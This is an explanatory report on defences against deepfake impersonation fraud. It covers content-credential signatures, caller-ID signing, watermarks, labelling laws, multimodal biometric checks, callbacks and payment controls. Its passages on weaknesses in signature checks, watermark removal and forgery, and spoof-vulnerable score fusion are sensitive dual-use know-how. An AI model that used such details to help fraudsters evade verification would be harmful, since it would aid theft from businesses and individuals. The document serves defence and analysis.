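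To check a file, a program recalculates the hash, tests the signature and looks up the certificate. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), a "valid" result means nobody has tampered with the record or the content since signing, although the signer may be unknown to C2PA. A "trusted" result means the signer is also on C2PA's list. The program may also find no Content Credentials.

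### What a valid signature shows

A valid signature shows that the record has not changed since the holder of a particular key signed it, but *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out that the record may still be false.

Suppose the impostor sends the bookkeeper a PDF invoice for the €38,000 deposit and signs it with his own key. The invoice is "valid" because nobody has altered it since he forged it. Even a "trusted" result might mislead her, because C2PA's list covers authorities that certify hardware and software. She may learn from it which program signed the invoice, but not whether the timber supplier wrote it. For that, she would need to see the supplier's own name in the certificate and know that it was the right name.

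A camera can also sign an accurate picture of something fake. In September 2026 Apple (2026) introduced Reference Image, an optional mode on the iPhone 18 Pro that does not use C2PA. The image sensor signs the pixels as it captures them, before any other part of the phone can alter them, and Apple's servers turn the result into a viewable picture. Two timestamps give the earliest and latest times the photographer could have taken it. One objection reported in InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) is that someone could photograph a screen. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, which does use C2PA, tests whether the subject was three-dimensional.

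Apple also designed its system so that outsiders cannot tell whether two pictures came from the same phone. This protects photographers in dangerous places, but it means the signature cannot show that the furniture maker's owner took a picture.

The standard has technical weaknesses as well. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, analysed versions 2.2 to 2.4 and advised against relying on them yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. In one of their examples, Adam Horshack signed an AI-generated image with a Nikon camera. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later one approved checking program still showed the signature as valid and another showed it as invalid. Neither reported the revocation, because the standard does not require such programs to check for one.

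Golaszewski and colleagues also changed the location stored in a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro without invalidating the signature, because the signature did not cover that part of the file. C2PA allows signatures to exclude parts of a file so that people can remove private details later, but this also allows someone to insert false ones.

Signed files may also stop validating. Under the specification, people can check a signature indefinitely if a trusted timestamp shows when it was made. Yet an image from a trial run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. C2PA froze an older list of certificates at the start of 2026 and promised that content signed under it would remain valid under the old rules, but a user who sees a failed check may not know that there are two sets of rules.

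Version 2.3 adopted some of the team's suggestions, but version 2.4, released in April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns. These flaws seem fixable, but the forged invoice is a more basic problem because better cryptography would not stop someone from signing false content.

### Why a missing record proves little

Most genuine files have no Content Credential. The device used to make the file may not add one, or the record may have been lost later. Screenshots, file conversions and most uploads don't preserve it, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

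Suppose a newspaper receives 1,000 genuine photographs and 10 fakes, and only 50 of the genuine ones have valid records. A photograph picked at random has a 0.99% chance of being fake. If it has no record, the chance rises to 1.04%, because 950 genuine photographs have none either. If 900 of the genuine photographs had records, a missing record would raise the chance to about 9%.

A missing provenance record could become useful evidence once nearly everyone signs genuine media and platforms keep the signatures. C2PA already advises people to treat files without credentials cautiously. That is reasonable for files that should have them, but applying the advice to every file would put most honest photographers under suspicion.

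### What the standard permits and what people receive

The C2PA standard already covered common image and video formats, MP3 and WAV audio, PDFs and Office documents before version 2.3, which C2PA (2026) announced in February. That version added live video, plain text documents and OGG Vorbis audio. Version 2.4 was current in July.

Live video was difficult because a broadcast has no finished file to hash. One of the two methods in version 2.3 of the C2PA specification puts a manifest in each segment of the stream, so that a viewer's software can check each segment as it arrives. C2PA presents this as a tool for broadcasting and streaming. A company could in principle use something similar for video meetings, but the signature would need to show that the video came from the participant's camera, because meeting software that signed whatever it received would also sign the output of a face-swap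 program.

In plain text, the manifest consists of invisible characters, which may survive copying and pasting but not retyping. Email has a separate signing system, DKIM, which mail servers use to sign messages as coming from their domain. DKIM can expose a forged address, but it does not help when the impostor has taken over the owner's account or registered a lookalike domain.

Devices and programs add Content Credentials to far fewer kinds of media than the standard allows. Leica released the first consumer camera with them in October 2023, and Nikon, Canon and Google have since released models that have them too. As of December 2026, Sony's service for photographers covered only still images. By mid-May, 54 products from 31 companies had passed C2PA's conformance programme, and more than 120 other companies had expressed interest.

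Large organisations that publish to many people may benefit first. In October 2026 Government Communications' *Content Credentials* announced a British trial on official content. A citizen who doubts a video of a minister could check whether the government signed it, but a real video from a bystander's phone would fail.

Two audits in 2026 tested what happens to media after it is uploaded. For one of them, the news outlet Indicator posted more than 200 AI-generated images and videos to five platforms in March. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

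Some of the failures came from incompatible marks. Meta's image generator did not add Content Credentials, although Meta helps run C2PA. It used a simpler, unsigned tag from IPTC, a news-industry body. IPTC says Instagram recognised the tag in some images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

In September, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues made 17 images and videos with ten popular tools and found machine-readable marks in 15 of them (*Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026). They uploaded the files to four platforms and checked for labels a day later.

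| Platform | Uploads labelled as AI |
|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 |
| X | 7 of 17 |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 |

Instagram did much better than in March, but the two audits used different tools, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. TikTok and YouTube failed to label OpenAI's files even though these carried intact Content Credentials. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their uploads, most of the original marks were gone. Someone who saved such a video and posted it elsewhere would therefore share a copy with less evidence of its origin than the original file had.

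The audit also examined real posts found through search terms such as "war" and "flood". Only 14 of the 43 deepfakes among them had a platform label. The audit judged posts by their pictures, so it gives no comparable figure for cloned voices.

The table summarises the position for each medium.

| Medium | Does the standard cover it? | Who adds records? | What does the recipient usually get? |
|---|---|---|---|
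| Photographs | Yes | Some cameras, phones and AI generators | Sometimes a label; the record is often lost |
| Recorded video | Yes | Some cameras and AI generators | Sometimes a label; the record is often lost |
| Live video | Since version 2.3 | Intended for broadcasters and streaming services | No record in an ordinary video meeting |
| Audio files | Yes, in common formats | Some AI generators and editing tools | Rarely a visible record |
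| Documents and plain text | Yes; plain text since version 2.3 | Some publishing tools | Rarely a visible record |
| Phone calls | No | Nobody | Nothing |

### Signing a caller's number

A phone call has no file to carry a manifest, so if an impostor plays a signed recording into a phone, the listener hears the recording but doesn't receive its signature. Phone companies can sign the information they send along with the sound, such as the caller's number.

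For a long time, callers could make almost any number appear on the recipient's screen. STIR/SHAKEN, a set of standards developed in North America, makes this harder. The caller's phone company attaches a signed token containing the calling number, the number called and the time. The recipient's phone company checks the signature before the phone rings.

The token also contains a grade. An A means the phone company knows the customer and has confirmed that they may use the number. A B means the company knows the customer but has not confirmed that they may use the number. A C means only that the signing company passed the call into the network, which is typical of calls from abroad.

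Suppose the furniture maker were in Ohio and a call appeared to come from the owner's mobile number. An A would be good evidence that the call came from his line, but not that the voice was his. Someone might have stolen his phone or persuaded the phone company to transfer his number to another SIM card. An impostor could also rent a number legitimately, receive an A for it and call with a voice clone. The bookkeeper might then see a "verified" mark beside the unfamiliar number and be reassured about the caller.

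US rules have required large phone companies to use STIR/SHAKEN on internet-based networks since June 2021. Older network equipment cannot carry the token, so a call that passes through it may arrive unsigned. In April 2025 the Federal Communications Commission proposed making companies authenticate calls on these older networks too.

The gap is wider for calls between countries. Canada has the same system and France has a similar one, but the British regulator, Ofcom, decided in February 2024 not to introduce one for the time being. A foreign phone company may have no certificate that the recipient's company accepts. The company that brings the call into the United States can sign it, but usually cannot know whether the caller has the right to use the number.

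Calls over WhatsApp and similar apps do not use STIR/SHAKEN. These apps tie each account to a phone number, but a fraudster can open an account with their own number and use the name and photograph of the person they are impersonating.

### Could a live voice carry a signature?

A device would have to collect evidence where the person speaks to authenticate speech itself. In April 2024 the FTC named OriginStory one of the winners of its competition for defences against voice cloning. Its developers, led by researchers at Arizona State University, proposed a microphone with extra sensors that detect the physical signs of a person speaking. The device would then mark the recording as human speech.

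This could expose a synthetic voice played through a loudspeaker. But a human mimic would pass, because the sensors detect that somebody is speaking, not who. Phones would also need the new microphone, and phone networks would have to preserve the mark. Until most honest callers' audio carried the mark, its absence would prove as little as a missing Content Credential.

*Combating Falsification of Speech Videos with Live Optical Signatures* (Schwartz, Yan and colleagues, 2025) proposes VeriLight, a device meant to protect videos of public speeches. It stands near the speaker and projects faint changes in light that people do not notice. The changes encode a signed summary of the speaker's identity and facial movements. Anyone who films the speech also records the light, so a checker can later compare the summary with the face in the video.

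Unlike Content Credentials, VeriLight works without the cooperation of the people filming. It is designed to reveal a changed face or altered lip movements, so it would not help on a phone call. Someone also has to set up the device beforehand, which is practical for a president's speech but not for the owner's call from an airport.

### What watermarks survive

A watermark is part of the picture, sound or text, so it can remain after a file loses its manifest. It can hold only a little information, often just a reference number. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) suggests using that number to find a full signed record stored elsewhere. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), also recommends combining watermarks with signed records.

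#### Images and video

An image watermark changes many pixels slightly, in a pattern that software can still detect after resizing or compression. In the September audit, the marks that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools look for seemed to survive uploading better than other signals. Both companies use Google's SynthID watermark in at least some of their output.

A watermark is more likely to survive an upload than a deliberate attempt to remove it. In a 2024 competition to erase invisible watermarks from images, the winning team removed 95.7% of them with little loss of image quality. The team knew what it was looking for and had time to refine its methods, so a casual user would probably do worse. But one skilled person could write a removal program that thousands of others could use.

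A video has many frames, so a detector may still find the mark after someone shortens the clip. An attacker has to remove the mark from the frames without causing flicker, but can otherwise use similar methods. Visible marks are much easier to remove. Young and colleagues cite an October 2025 report that tools for removing the logo from OpenAI's Sora 2 videos were already widespread.

#### Audio

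Audio watermarks hide a faint signal under the speech. O'Reilly, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Audio Watermarks are Shallow*, tested leading methods that add the signal after a program has generated the voice. They removed the watermarks without knowing how the methods worked and with little damage to the sound. They suggest that adding the signal afterwards is the weakness, because a program can then change the fine detail of the recording while keeping the words and the voice.

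On an ordinary phone call, any part of the watermark above the line's frequency range would be lost, and compression could damage the rest. The recipient would also need software to detect the watermark during the call.

#### Text

A text watermark has to influence the choice of words, since text has no pixels to adjust. In a method published by Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues in 2023, a secret rule divides the vocabulary into "green" words and others before each new word, and the model is made more likely to choose green ones. A detector uses the same rule to count the green words in a text.

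Suppose half the vocabulary is green each time. An ordinary text of 400 words would contain about 200 green words, and a watermarked one perhaps 300. A detector that raises an alarm at 240 would catch the watermarked text and wrongly flag only about three ordinary texts in 100,000. But in a 40-word email, chance variation is relatively larger. To keep false alarms equally rare, the detector would need 33 green words, and the watermarked email would have only about 30, so the detector would usually miss it.

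Paraphrasing also weakens the signal, because the new words are green only about half the time. Young and colleagues left text out of their main analysis partly for these reasons. So the short email to the bookkeeper is close to the worst case for a watermark, as it was for comparing writing styles.

#### Removal, forgery and tools without watermarks

In 2023 Zhang, Edelman and colleagues gave a theoretical reason to doubt that any watermark can resist every attack. Suppose an attacker can make small random changes to a text or image and tell whether each version is still good. By repeating this many times, he can reach a version as good as the original that no longer carries the watermark. The argument assumes he can do both things well, so it does not show that removal is always easy.

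A public detector can make a watermark easier to remove, because an attacker can keep altering a file until the detector no longer finds the watermark. Keeping the detector secret avoids this, but then the bookkeeper cannot use it either.

People can also cause false detections deliberately. Someone who wants to discredit a genuine video could add an AI watermark to it, or pass it through an AI editor that changes almost nothing but adds the watermark automatically. A politician caught on camera could then point to the watermark as evidence that the video was fake. A signed history of the edits would help settle the matter, if the software kept one.

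In fraud, the choice of tool may matter more than whether a watermark can be removed or forged. A fraudster can run a freely available voice-cloning model on his own computer and skip any step that adds a watermark. In early versions of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, a user could turn off the watermark by deleting one line of code. Detectors of synthetic speech make errors, but they do not depend on the fraudster using a tool that adds a watermark.

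### Laws that require marks and labels

The European Union, California and China all require companies to mark AI-generated media. Under the EU's AI Act, developers' systems must add machine-readable marks to the images, audio, video and text they generate. The Act separately requires anyone who uses AI to make deepfakes to disclose this visibly, unless they are acting in a purely personal capacity.

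The duties began on 2 August 2026. Rijsbosch and colleagues mention a four-month grace period for systems already on the market, which ended at the start of December. Their September test therefore took place before every developer had to comply.

Companies can use a voluntary code of practice, which includes standard EU icons, to meet the duties. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) describes the code's second draft, which encouraged developers to record which system made or changed a file, when, and what kind of edit it performed. An investigator would learn more from this record than from a plain "AI" label, but not who typed the request.

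California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio, but not text, from generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Young and colleagues give August 2026 as the date from which developers must add a hidden disclosure, offer users a visible one and provide a public detection tool. Under the law, marks should be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" as far as technology allows. The Microsoft team considers that goal unrealistic at present, and warns that public detectors need extra safeguards against attackers who use them for practice.

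China's AI labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. They require visible or audible labels on content that could mislead people, along with hidden labels in the file's metadata. An audio label can be a spoken notice or a distinctive rhythm. Platforms must look for the hidden labels and warn users about suspected AI content. A user can ask a developer for a version without the visible label but must accept responsibility for labelling it. The developer must keep a record of the request for at least six months.

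| Rules | Media | Who has duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Machine-readable marks on images, audio, video and text; visible disclosure of deepfakes and some published text | Developers; professional users | 2 August 2026, with four more months for existing systems |
| California AI Transparency Act | Images, audio and video | Large developers; later, platforms and makers of recording devices | August 2026; platforms January 2027; devices January 2028 |
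| China's labelling measures | Text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes | Developers, platforms and users who publish | 1 September 2025 |

These laws give a fraudster little reason to label a fake, since he already risks prison for fraud and a label would ruin the deception. They can still affect him indirectly if he uses a popular commercial service, because his output may contain a mark that helps investigators trace it. To avoid that, he has to find another tool or remove the mark, which takes some effort, though perhaps not much.

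From January 2027, California will also prohibit websites that host AI systems for download from knowingly offering systems that fail to add the required disclosures. This could make such systems harder for beginners to find, but it will not affect copies already downloaded or websites outside California's jurisdiction.

Labels can do more on a social media platform than in a phone call, because the platform can check each upload before anyone sees it. The bookkeeper has no such intermediary. Even if every commercial voice generator marked its output and the impostor used one of them, her phone would have to detect the mark before she agreed to pay.

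## Does checking several modalities, or none of them, work better?

A bank or company that can't tell where a voice came from has two other options. It can check a second modality, so that someone with a cloned voice also has to fake a face. Or it can ignore faces and voices and check something imitation doesn't affect, such as whether the owner confirms a payment when the bookkeeper rings his usual number.

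### Requiring both, accepting either, or adding the scores

Suppose a bank's app compares a customer's face and voice with enrolled samples. The bank could require both checks to pass, accept a pass on either one, or add the two similarity scores and compare the total with a single threshold.

Suppose also that ordinary impostors pass each check 0.1% of the time and that each check rejects 5% of genuine customers. A fraudster has a clone of a customer's voice that passes the voice check 80% of the time. He has no fake of the customer's face, so he shows his own and does no better on the face check than an ordinary impostor. If the two checks make errors independently, multiplying the probabilities gives the figures in the table.

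| Policy | Ordinary impostors accepted | Fraudster with cloned voice accepted | Genuine customers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face only | 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% |
| Voice only | 0.1% | 80% | 5% |
| Require both | 0.0001% | 0.08% | 9.75% |
| Accept either | 0.2% | 80.02% | 0.25% |

When the bank requires both checks, the fraudster's chance of passing is 80% of 0.1%, or 0.08%. When it accepts either, his chance is 80.02%, because both checks reject him only 19.98% of the time (20% of 99.9%).

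Requiring both a face check and a voice check almost always keeps out a fraudster with a cloned voice, but mainly because of the face check, which on its own would let him in 0.1% of the time. Adding the voice check reduces that risk by only a fifth and nearly doubles the number of genuine customers turned away. Against ordinary impostors, the same voice check reduces the risk a thousandfold, so a bank that tested only with ordinary impostors would greatly overestimate how much the voice check helps against a cloned voice.

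Accepting either a face or a voice is convenient for a customer with a sore throat or a broken camera. But if a bank adds a voice option to a face login, this fraudster's chance of getting in rises from 0.1% to about 80%.

Adding the scores lets a strong result make up for a weak one. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, genuine customers usually get about 0.7 on each check, strangers get about 0.2, and the bank accepts any total of at least 1.0. A customer in a dark room might score 0.35 for her face and 0.7 for her voice and still get in. A fraudster whose voice clone scores 0.75 needs only 0.25 from the face check, which many strangers' faces would reach. The bank could also require at least 0.4 on each check, but that would shut out the customer in the dark room too.

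### When one source fakes both

Multiplying the two checks' pass rates works only if attackers who pass one check are no more or less likely to pass the other. Suppose one attacker in ten has software that fools both checks and the other nine have software that fools neither. Tested separately, each check lets in 10% of attackers, so multiplication predicts that 1% will pass both. In fact 10% do, because the second check stops nobody the first let through.

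Real attackers probably fall between these extremes. A long, clear interview gives an impostor good material for imitating both the target's face and voice, while both are hard to imitate if the target has no online presence. A single photograph can be enough for both, since FOICE generates a voice from a face.

Both checks can also wrongly reject the same genuine customers. A poor connection may spoil both the picture and the sound, so a bank that requires both checks might reject fewer than 9.75% of genuine customers.

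### Tests in which one modality was fake

Engineers long assumed that an impostor would have to fake every trait that a system checked. *Robustness of multimodal biometric fusion methods against spoof attacks* (Rodrigues, Ling and Govindaraju, 2009) examined what happens when one fake succeeds, and proposed two rules that account for how secure each trait is. *Evaluation of biometric spoofing in a multimodal system* (Rodrigues, Kamat and Govindaraju, 2010) reported that false acceptances rose "dramatically" when an impostor faked either the face or the fingerprint. *Multimodal fusion vulnerability to non-zero effort (spoof) imposters* (Johnson, Tan and Schuckers, 2010) extended such tests to systems that check face, iris and fingerprint.

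These early studies assumed perfect copies, according to Akhtar, Fumera and colleagues in *Robustness Analysis of Likelihood Ratio Score Fusion Rule for Multimodal Biometric Systems*. The team simulated weaker fakes, using face and fingerprint scores from 517 people. Their system used a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable a pair of scores is for a genuine user than for an impostor, and they set it to accept 1% of ordinary impostors. It accepted more than half of the impostors with fake fingerprints once the fakes' scores had moved a little over 15% of the way from a stranger's towards the real user's.

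Fake faces did less damage than fake fingerprints, although strong ones still raised the acceptance rate above 10%. The fingerprint check distinguished people better than the face check, so it caught more of the impostors who had only a fake face. A system can therefore be most vulnerable when an attacker fakes the trait that its most accurate check measures.

In *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems*, Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2016) used physical fakes of fingerprints and faces. The fingerprints were cast in materials such as gelatine and silicone, from moulds of people's fingers made with their cooperation. The faces were videos on a phone or printed photographs, some with the eyes cut out so that the impostor could blink. The researchers set every rule to reject 2% of genuine users and measured how many impostors got through with one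 fake trait and one of their own.

| Rule | No fake | Fake fingerprint | Fake face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the scores | 0.0% | 23.2% | 15.3% |
| Multiply the scores | 0.0% | 23.4% | 4.9% |
| Require both to pass one threshold | 3.8% | 53.5% | 9.3% |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.0% | 37.8% | 3.1% |
| Likelihood ratio adjusted for fakes, from 2009 | 0.4% | 49.8% | 4.0% |
| Classifier trained on simulated fakes | 0.0% | 17.9% | 19.1% |

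Requiring both checks did worst against fake fingerprints. This result differs from the bank example because the thresholds were set differently. The bank kept each check as strict as before and so rejected more genuine customers. Biggio and colleagues held those rejections at 2%, which forced them to make both checks lenient. An impostor with a fake fingerprint still had to pass the face check with his own face, so that check must have accepted more than half of such impostors. Requiring both checks gives good protection only if the one the impostor hasn't faked is strict enough to stop a stranger by itself.

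The exact ranking of the rules is uncertain because results for fake fingerprints varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 12 to 28 percentage points. The 2009 rule may have done poorly because its designers assumed that fakes would be perfect copies. Biggio and colleagues found that most fake fingers and faces scored between a stranger and the real person, so the assumption was too pessimistic for them. The assumption may be more accurate for voice clones, whose similarity scores came close to those of genuine recordings in tests by Hong and colleagues.

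Using the median instead of the average limits the effect of a single high score. With scores of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9, the average is 0.43 but the median is 0.2, so one good fake does not raise the combined score. *Robust multimodal face and fingerprint fusion in the presence of spoofing attacks* (Wild, Radu and colleagues, 2016) presents a method that discards scores far from the median and averages the rest, while also taking liveness scores into account. But the median of two scores is their average, so a bank that checks only one face and one voice would need a third measurement.

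*Possibility of spoof attack against robustness of multibiometric authentication systems*, a 2011 simulation study, found, however, that systems that combined biometric checks generally resisted fakes better than single checks did, though not always.

### The price of letting people choose

A hand injury, a face mask or the loss of a voice may prevent someone from using a particular check, so many systems accept whatever the person can provide. In *Flexibility Has a Price*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects security. They tested seven options, using face, iris and hand checks alone and in every combination, and set each to accept about 1% of ordinary impostors. The weakest option let in 1.21%, but 4.42% could get in through at least one of the seven.

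The three single checks seldom accepted the same impostor, so the chance of passing at least one was nearly the sum of their separate false acceptance rates. Someone who looks like the customer rarely has a similar hand. An impostor who tried only his face succeeded 1.03% of the time, but if he could switch to another check after a rejection, his chance rose to 3.31% within three attempts. A bank can reduce this risk by setting one limit on failed attempts across all the checks instead of a separate limit for each.

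The rate for face and voice rose from 1.68% to 2.52%, but the test had only 43 people and the increase came from 11 attempts, so it could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues also did not test fakes. If an attacker uses a voice clone, a system that lets people pass on voice alone is at least as weak as its voice check, however good the other options are.

NIST's login rules allow similar switching. After too many failed attempts, a service must disable the biometric and offer another method if one is available. That method may be a different biometric. But the person also needs a physical device, which limits what an impostor gains by switching.

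### Detectors that use both picture and sound

A video gives a detector more evidence than a phone call does. Software can look for signs of synthesis in the picture and in the sound, and can also check whether the two match. For example, lips have to close to make a "p" or a "b", so a video in which they stay open during those sounds is suspicious.

If a fraudster puts a cloned voice over genuine footage, a detector that examines only the picture cannot detect the fake. A joint detector can miss it too if it averages its results. Suppose it gives the picture a fakeness score of 5% and the sound a score of 90%. The average is 47.5%, so a detector with a threshold of 50% passes the video. It would catch this fake if it raised an alarm whenever either score was high, but it would also wrongly flag more genuine videos. If each half wrongly flags 5% of genuine videos and their errors are independent,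 the two together flag 9.75%.

The sound score may also be unreliable. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Audio Deepfake Detection with Modular Statistical Transformations* (Thani, Singh and Singh, 2026) describes an audio detector that was right about 95% to 96% of the time on recordings from the collection it was trained on. On a different collection it was right only about 63% of the time, even after the researchers adjusted it with unlabelled recordings from that collection. A joint detector that relied on such a component to catch a cloned voice over genuine video would often fail unless the lip movements revealed the fake.

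Tests of joint detectors have given mixed results. In 2021 Hasam Khalid and colleagues released FakeAVCeleb, a collection of about 20,000 fake videos of celebrities. Only 500 combine genuine video with fake sound, so a detector can do badly on these and still have a high overall score. In the team's first experiments, separate picture and sound detectors that voted on the result did best, and networks that processed both together did worst.

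Later joint detectors did far better. In 2024 a team led by Trevine Oorloff reported 98.6% accuracy on FakeAVCeleb with a detector that first learned how faces and voices go together in genuine videos. But in 2025 Stefan Smeu and colleagues found that fake videos in FakeAVCeleb and another large collection began with a very brief silence. That silence alone separated real from fake almost perfectly, and existing detectors did worse once the researchers removed it. High scores on these collections are therefore weak evidence that a detector can spot a mismatch between lips and voice.

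Smeu and colleagues suggest training only on genuine videos, so that a detector can't learn the quirks of particular fakes. That seems sensible, but a live meeting brings other problems. A poor connection can put a genuine speaker's voice out of sync with the picture. An impostor can turn off the camera, say it is broken, or generate a face and voice that match each other, as the people impersonating Arup staff may have done.

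### Why the second channel must come from the recipient's own records

The bookkeeper at the furniture maker can avoid judging faces and voices by confirming the request through another channel, but she has to choose that channel herself.

Suppose she thinks the request for €38,000 is as likely to be fake as genuine, and she phones the owner on the number in her own contacts. He will confirm a genuine request. If the request is fake, she will hear a "yes" only if a fraudster has taken over the line, say 1% of the time. So a "yes" raises the odds that the request is genuine from even to 100 to 1.

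If she instead calls a number given in the email, a fraudster who sent the email will answer and say "yes" too. She would get the same answer whether the request was genuine or fake, so the odds remain one to one even though the call adds a second channel and a second modality.

The same applies to a call from the other side, such as the supposed lawyer's call to Fideuram's chairman, and to a meeting link in a suspicious message. A number in the company's records can also be unsafe if someone recently changed it at the fraudster's request. NIST treats changing the phone number that receives login codes as adding a new login method, subject to the same controls. A company could treat a director's or supplier's new number with similar caution.

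### Checks that ignore appearance and sound

A *callback* checks that whoever controls a known number or account confirms the request. A better voice clone does not help a fraudster who never receives the call. The check can still fail if the fraudster has had the number transferred to his own SIM card, or if the bookkeeper can't reach the owner, who is on a plane, and pays anyway. A company can deal with the second problem by withholding payment when nobody answers, but some genuine deposits will then be late.

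The callback also has to reach the person the fraudster is imitating. At Fideuram, that was the head of the parent company, not the chairman who ordered the transfers. The best evidence for callbacks comes from cases such as the fake kidnapping in California, which the mother exposed by calling her daughter. Such cases show that a callback can work, but not how often people remember to make one under pressure.

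An *agreed code word* verifies that the caller knows a secret. Kimberly Hyun, the marketing researcher, recommended one to Arshad for relatives to confirm each other's identity. It works in any channel and costs nothing, but a fraudster who has broken into someone's messages may find it there. He could also ring the owner, pose as the bookkeeper and ask for the word. A frightened parent may forget to ask for it. Hyun's recommendation is expert advice, not the result of a trial, although the Ferrari executive's question about a book was a similar test and ended the call.

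*Cryptographic sign-in* verifies that someone has a particular device or key. It uses the same kind of signature as a Content Credential. At each login, the website sends a new random number, the device signs it with its private key, and the website checks the signature with the public key it received at registration. The login doesn't depend on the person's face or voice unless the device uses a biometric to unlock the key.

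Cryptographic sign-in also protects against fake websites. If a customer types a one-time code into a fraudster's copy of a bank's website, the fraudster can pass it on to the real bank within seconds because, as NIST points out, a typed code is not tied to a particular session. With WebAuthn, a common standard for cryptographic sign-in, the device selects a key according to the website's verified address, so a lookalike site can't obtain a signature that the real site would accept.

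This check has better evidence than the others. In 2019 Google reported that codes sent by text message had blocked 76% of targeted attacks on accounts, while no user who relied only on security keys had fallen victim. In 2022 three employees of Cloudflare, an internet company, entered their passwords on a fake login page, but the attackers could not log in without the employees' security keys.

These results concern access to accounts, not requests for money. If the owner has to approve each payment in the bank's app with his own key, a fraudster who imitates him to the bookkeeper can't approve one. But the fraudster may deceive the owner into approving a payment. Someone who has lost a key also needs another way to log in. In a 2025 lawsuit, the bleach maker Clorox alleged that a contractor's help desk had reset passwords for a caller who simply claimed to be an employee. With a help desk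 like that, a caller could get around a strong login without a voice clone.

A *second approver* verifies that another person agrees to the payment. Suppose each of two employees would spot 60% of fakes. If they judge independently, both miss only 16%. If the second relies on the first's word, the pair may miss nearly 40%, almost as many as one employee alone. At Fideuram, the payment passed through a second person, the finance director, who acted on the real chairman's instructions.

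Approvers can also stop paying attention. NIST no longer allows logins in which a user only compares two codes and taps to approve, because attackers have sent people so many requests that some approved one to make them stop. A finance manager with 30 routine payments to approve each afternoon might also approve them without checking. Limiting second approval to new recipients and large sums should help, provided the approver checks the request with its supposed source.

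A *payee-name check* compares the name entered for a payment with the name on the receiving account. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to offer this for euro transfers, so the bookkeeper should see a warning if the timber supplier's supposed account belongs to someone else. The check fails if the fraudster has opened an account in a company name that matches his invoice. He can also explain a mismatch in advance, for example by saying the supplier uses a payment agent. SurePay, which provides the check to Dutch banks, says it has greatly reduced fraud, but has a commercial interest in saying so.

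The European duty does not apply to banks in mainland China or Hong Kong, where most of Fideuram's money went. Even where the check is available, a match shows only who holds the account, not whether the owner ordered the timber.

A *payment delay* gives people time to make the other checks, though it verifies nothing itself. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than before if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. A delay can fail if the fraudster keeps the victim convinced until it ends, and it inconveniences honest customers who need to buy a house or pay wages.

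Recoveries suggest that time matters. The FBI reported that its recovery team froze about two-thirds of the money at stake in the cases it handled in 2024, and a Chinese bank blocked a large part of Fideuram's transfers. In both examples, victims had already sent the money, so the recoveries don't show how many victims would have changed their minds during a delay. But the mother in California learned the truth about five hours after the first call, and the bookkeeper might need to wait only until the owner's plane lands.

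## When does closing one route reduce total harm?

A bank that strengthens its face check may drive some fraudsters to its phone line, where they can use voice clones. Whether its customers lose less money overall depends on how many fraudsters switch, how often they succeed by phone and how much they take each time.

### How an attacker chooses a route

In a simple model, an attacker calculates his expected profit from each route, which is his chance of success times the money he would gain, minus the cost of trying. He picks the route with the highest expected profit and quits if all of them are negative. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) applies much the same test to online crime, where the cost includes finding a suitable victim and getting the money out.

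In an invented example, fraudsters make 1,000 attempts in one year to get into a bank's accounts by showing its app a fake face. Each attempt costs them €60, and 10% succeed, bringing in €5,000 each. The average attempt therefore brings in €500, or €440 after costs.

A voice-clone call to the bank's phone line would succeed 8% of the time and bring in €6,000 when it did, for an average of €480 a call. The fraudsters behind 400 of the attempts speak the customers' language and could make a call for €100. The rest would have to hire a fluent speaker, at €450 a call. All the fraudsters start by attacking the face check because it pays best. Then the bank improves that check, and the success rate of attacks on it falls to 2%.

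| Profit per attempt | Face, before | Face, after | Voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent fraudsters (400 attempts) | €440 | €40 | €380 |
| Other fraudsters (600 attempts) | €440 | €40 | €30 |

The fluent fraudsters switch to impersonating voices, and the others continue impersonating faces. The non-fluent fraudsters would have quit if the new check had also made face attempts more expensive and hiring a fluent speaker had cost more than €480.

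The model assumes that fraudsters know their chances of success on each route and keep everything the customers lose. In practice, they have to learn their chances by trial and error, and accomplices usually take a share. The model also covers only people who want money, which may not matter to someone who makes fake nudes to humiliate a former partner.

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, a guide for police, gives a similar account of ordinary crime. Offenders switch targets or methods only when the reward justifies the added risk and effort, which depends on their motivation, their skills and the opportunities nearby. If a local supermarket improves its security, a casual shoplifter is unlikely to travel to a distant one. A fraudster can reach the app and the phone line from the same desk, so distance matters less and a lack of skill is more likely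 to stop him.

### The displacement ratio

Before the bank improved its face check, 100 successful frauds cost its customers €500,000. Afterwards, the 600 remaining face attempts led to 12 successful frauds and €60,000 of losses, while the 400 voice attempts led to 32 and €192,000. Total losses fell by about half, to €252,000.

The *displacement ratio* is the harm added on other routes divided by the harm removed on the protected route. Here it is €192,000 divided by €440,000, or about 0.44. Total harm falls when the ratio is below one and rises when it is above one.

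| What happens after the face check improves | Face losses | Voice losses | Total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody switches | €100,000 | €0 | €100,000 | 0 |
| 400 attempts switch | €60,000 | €192,000 | €252,000 | 0.44 |
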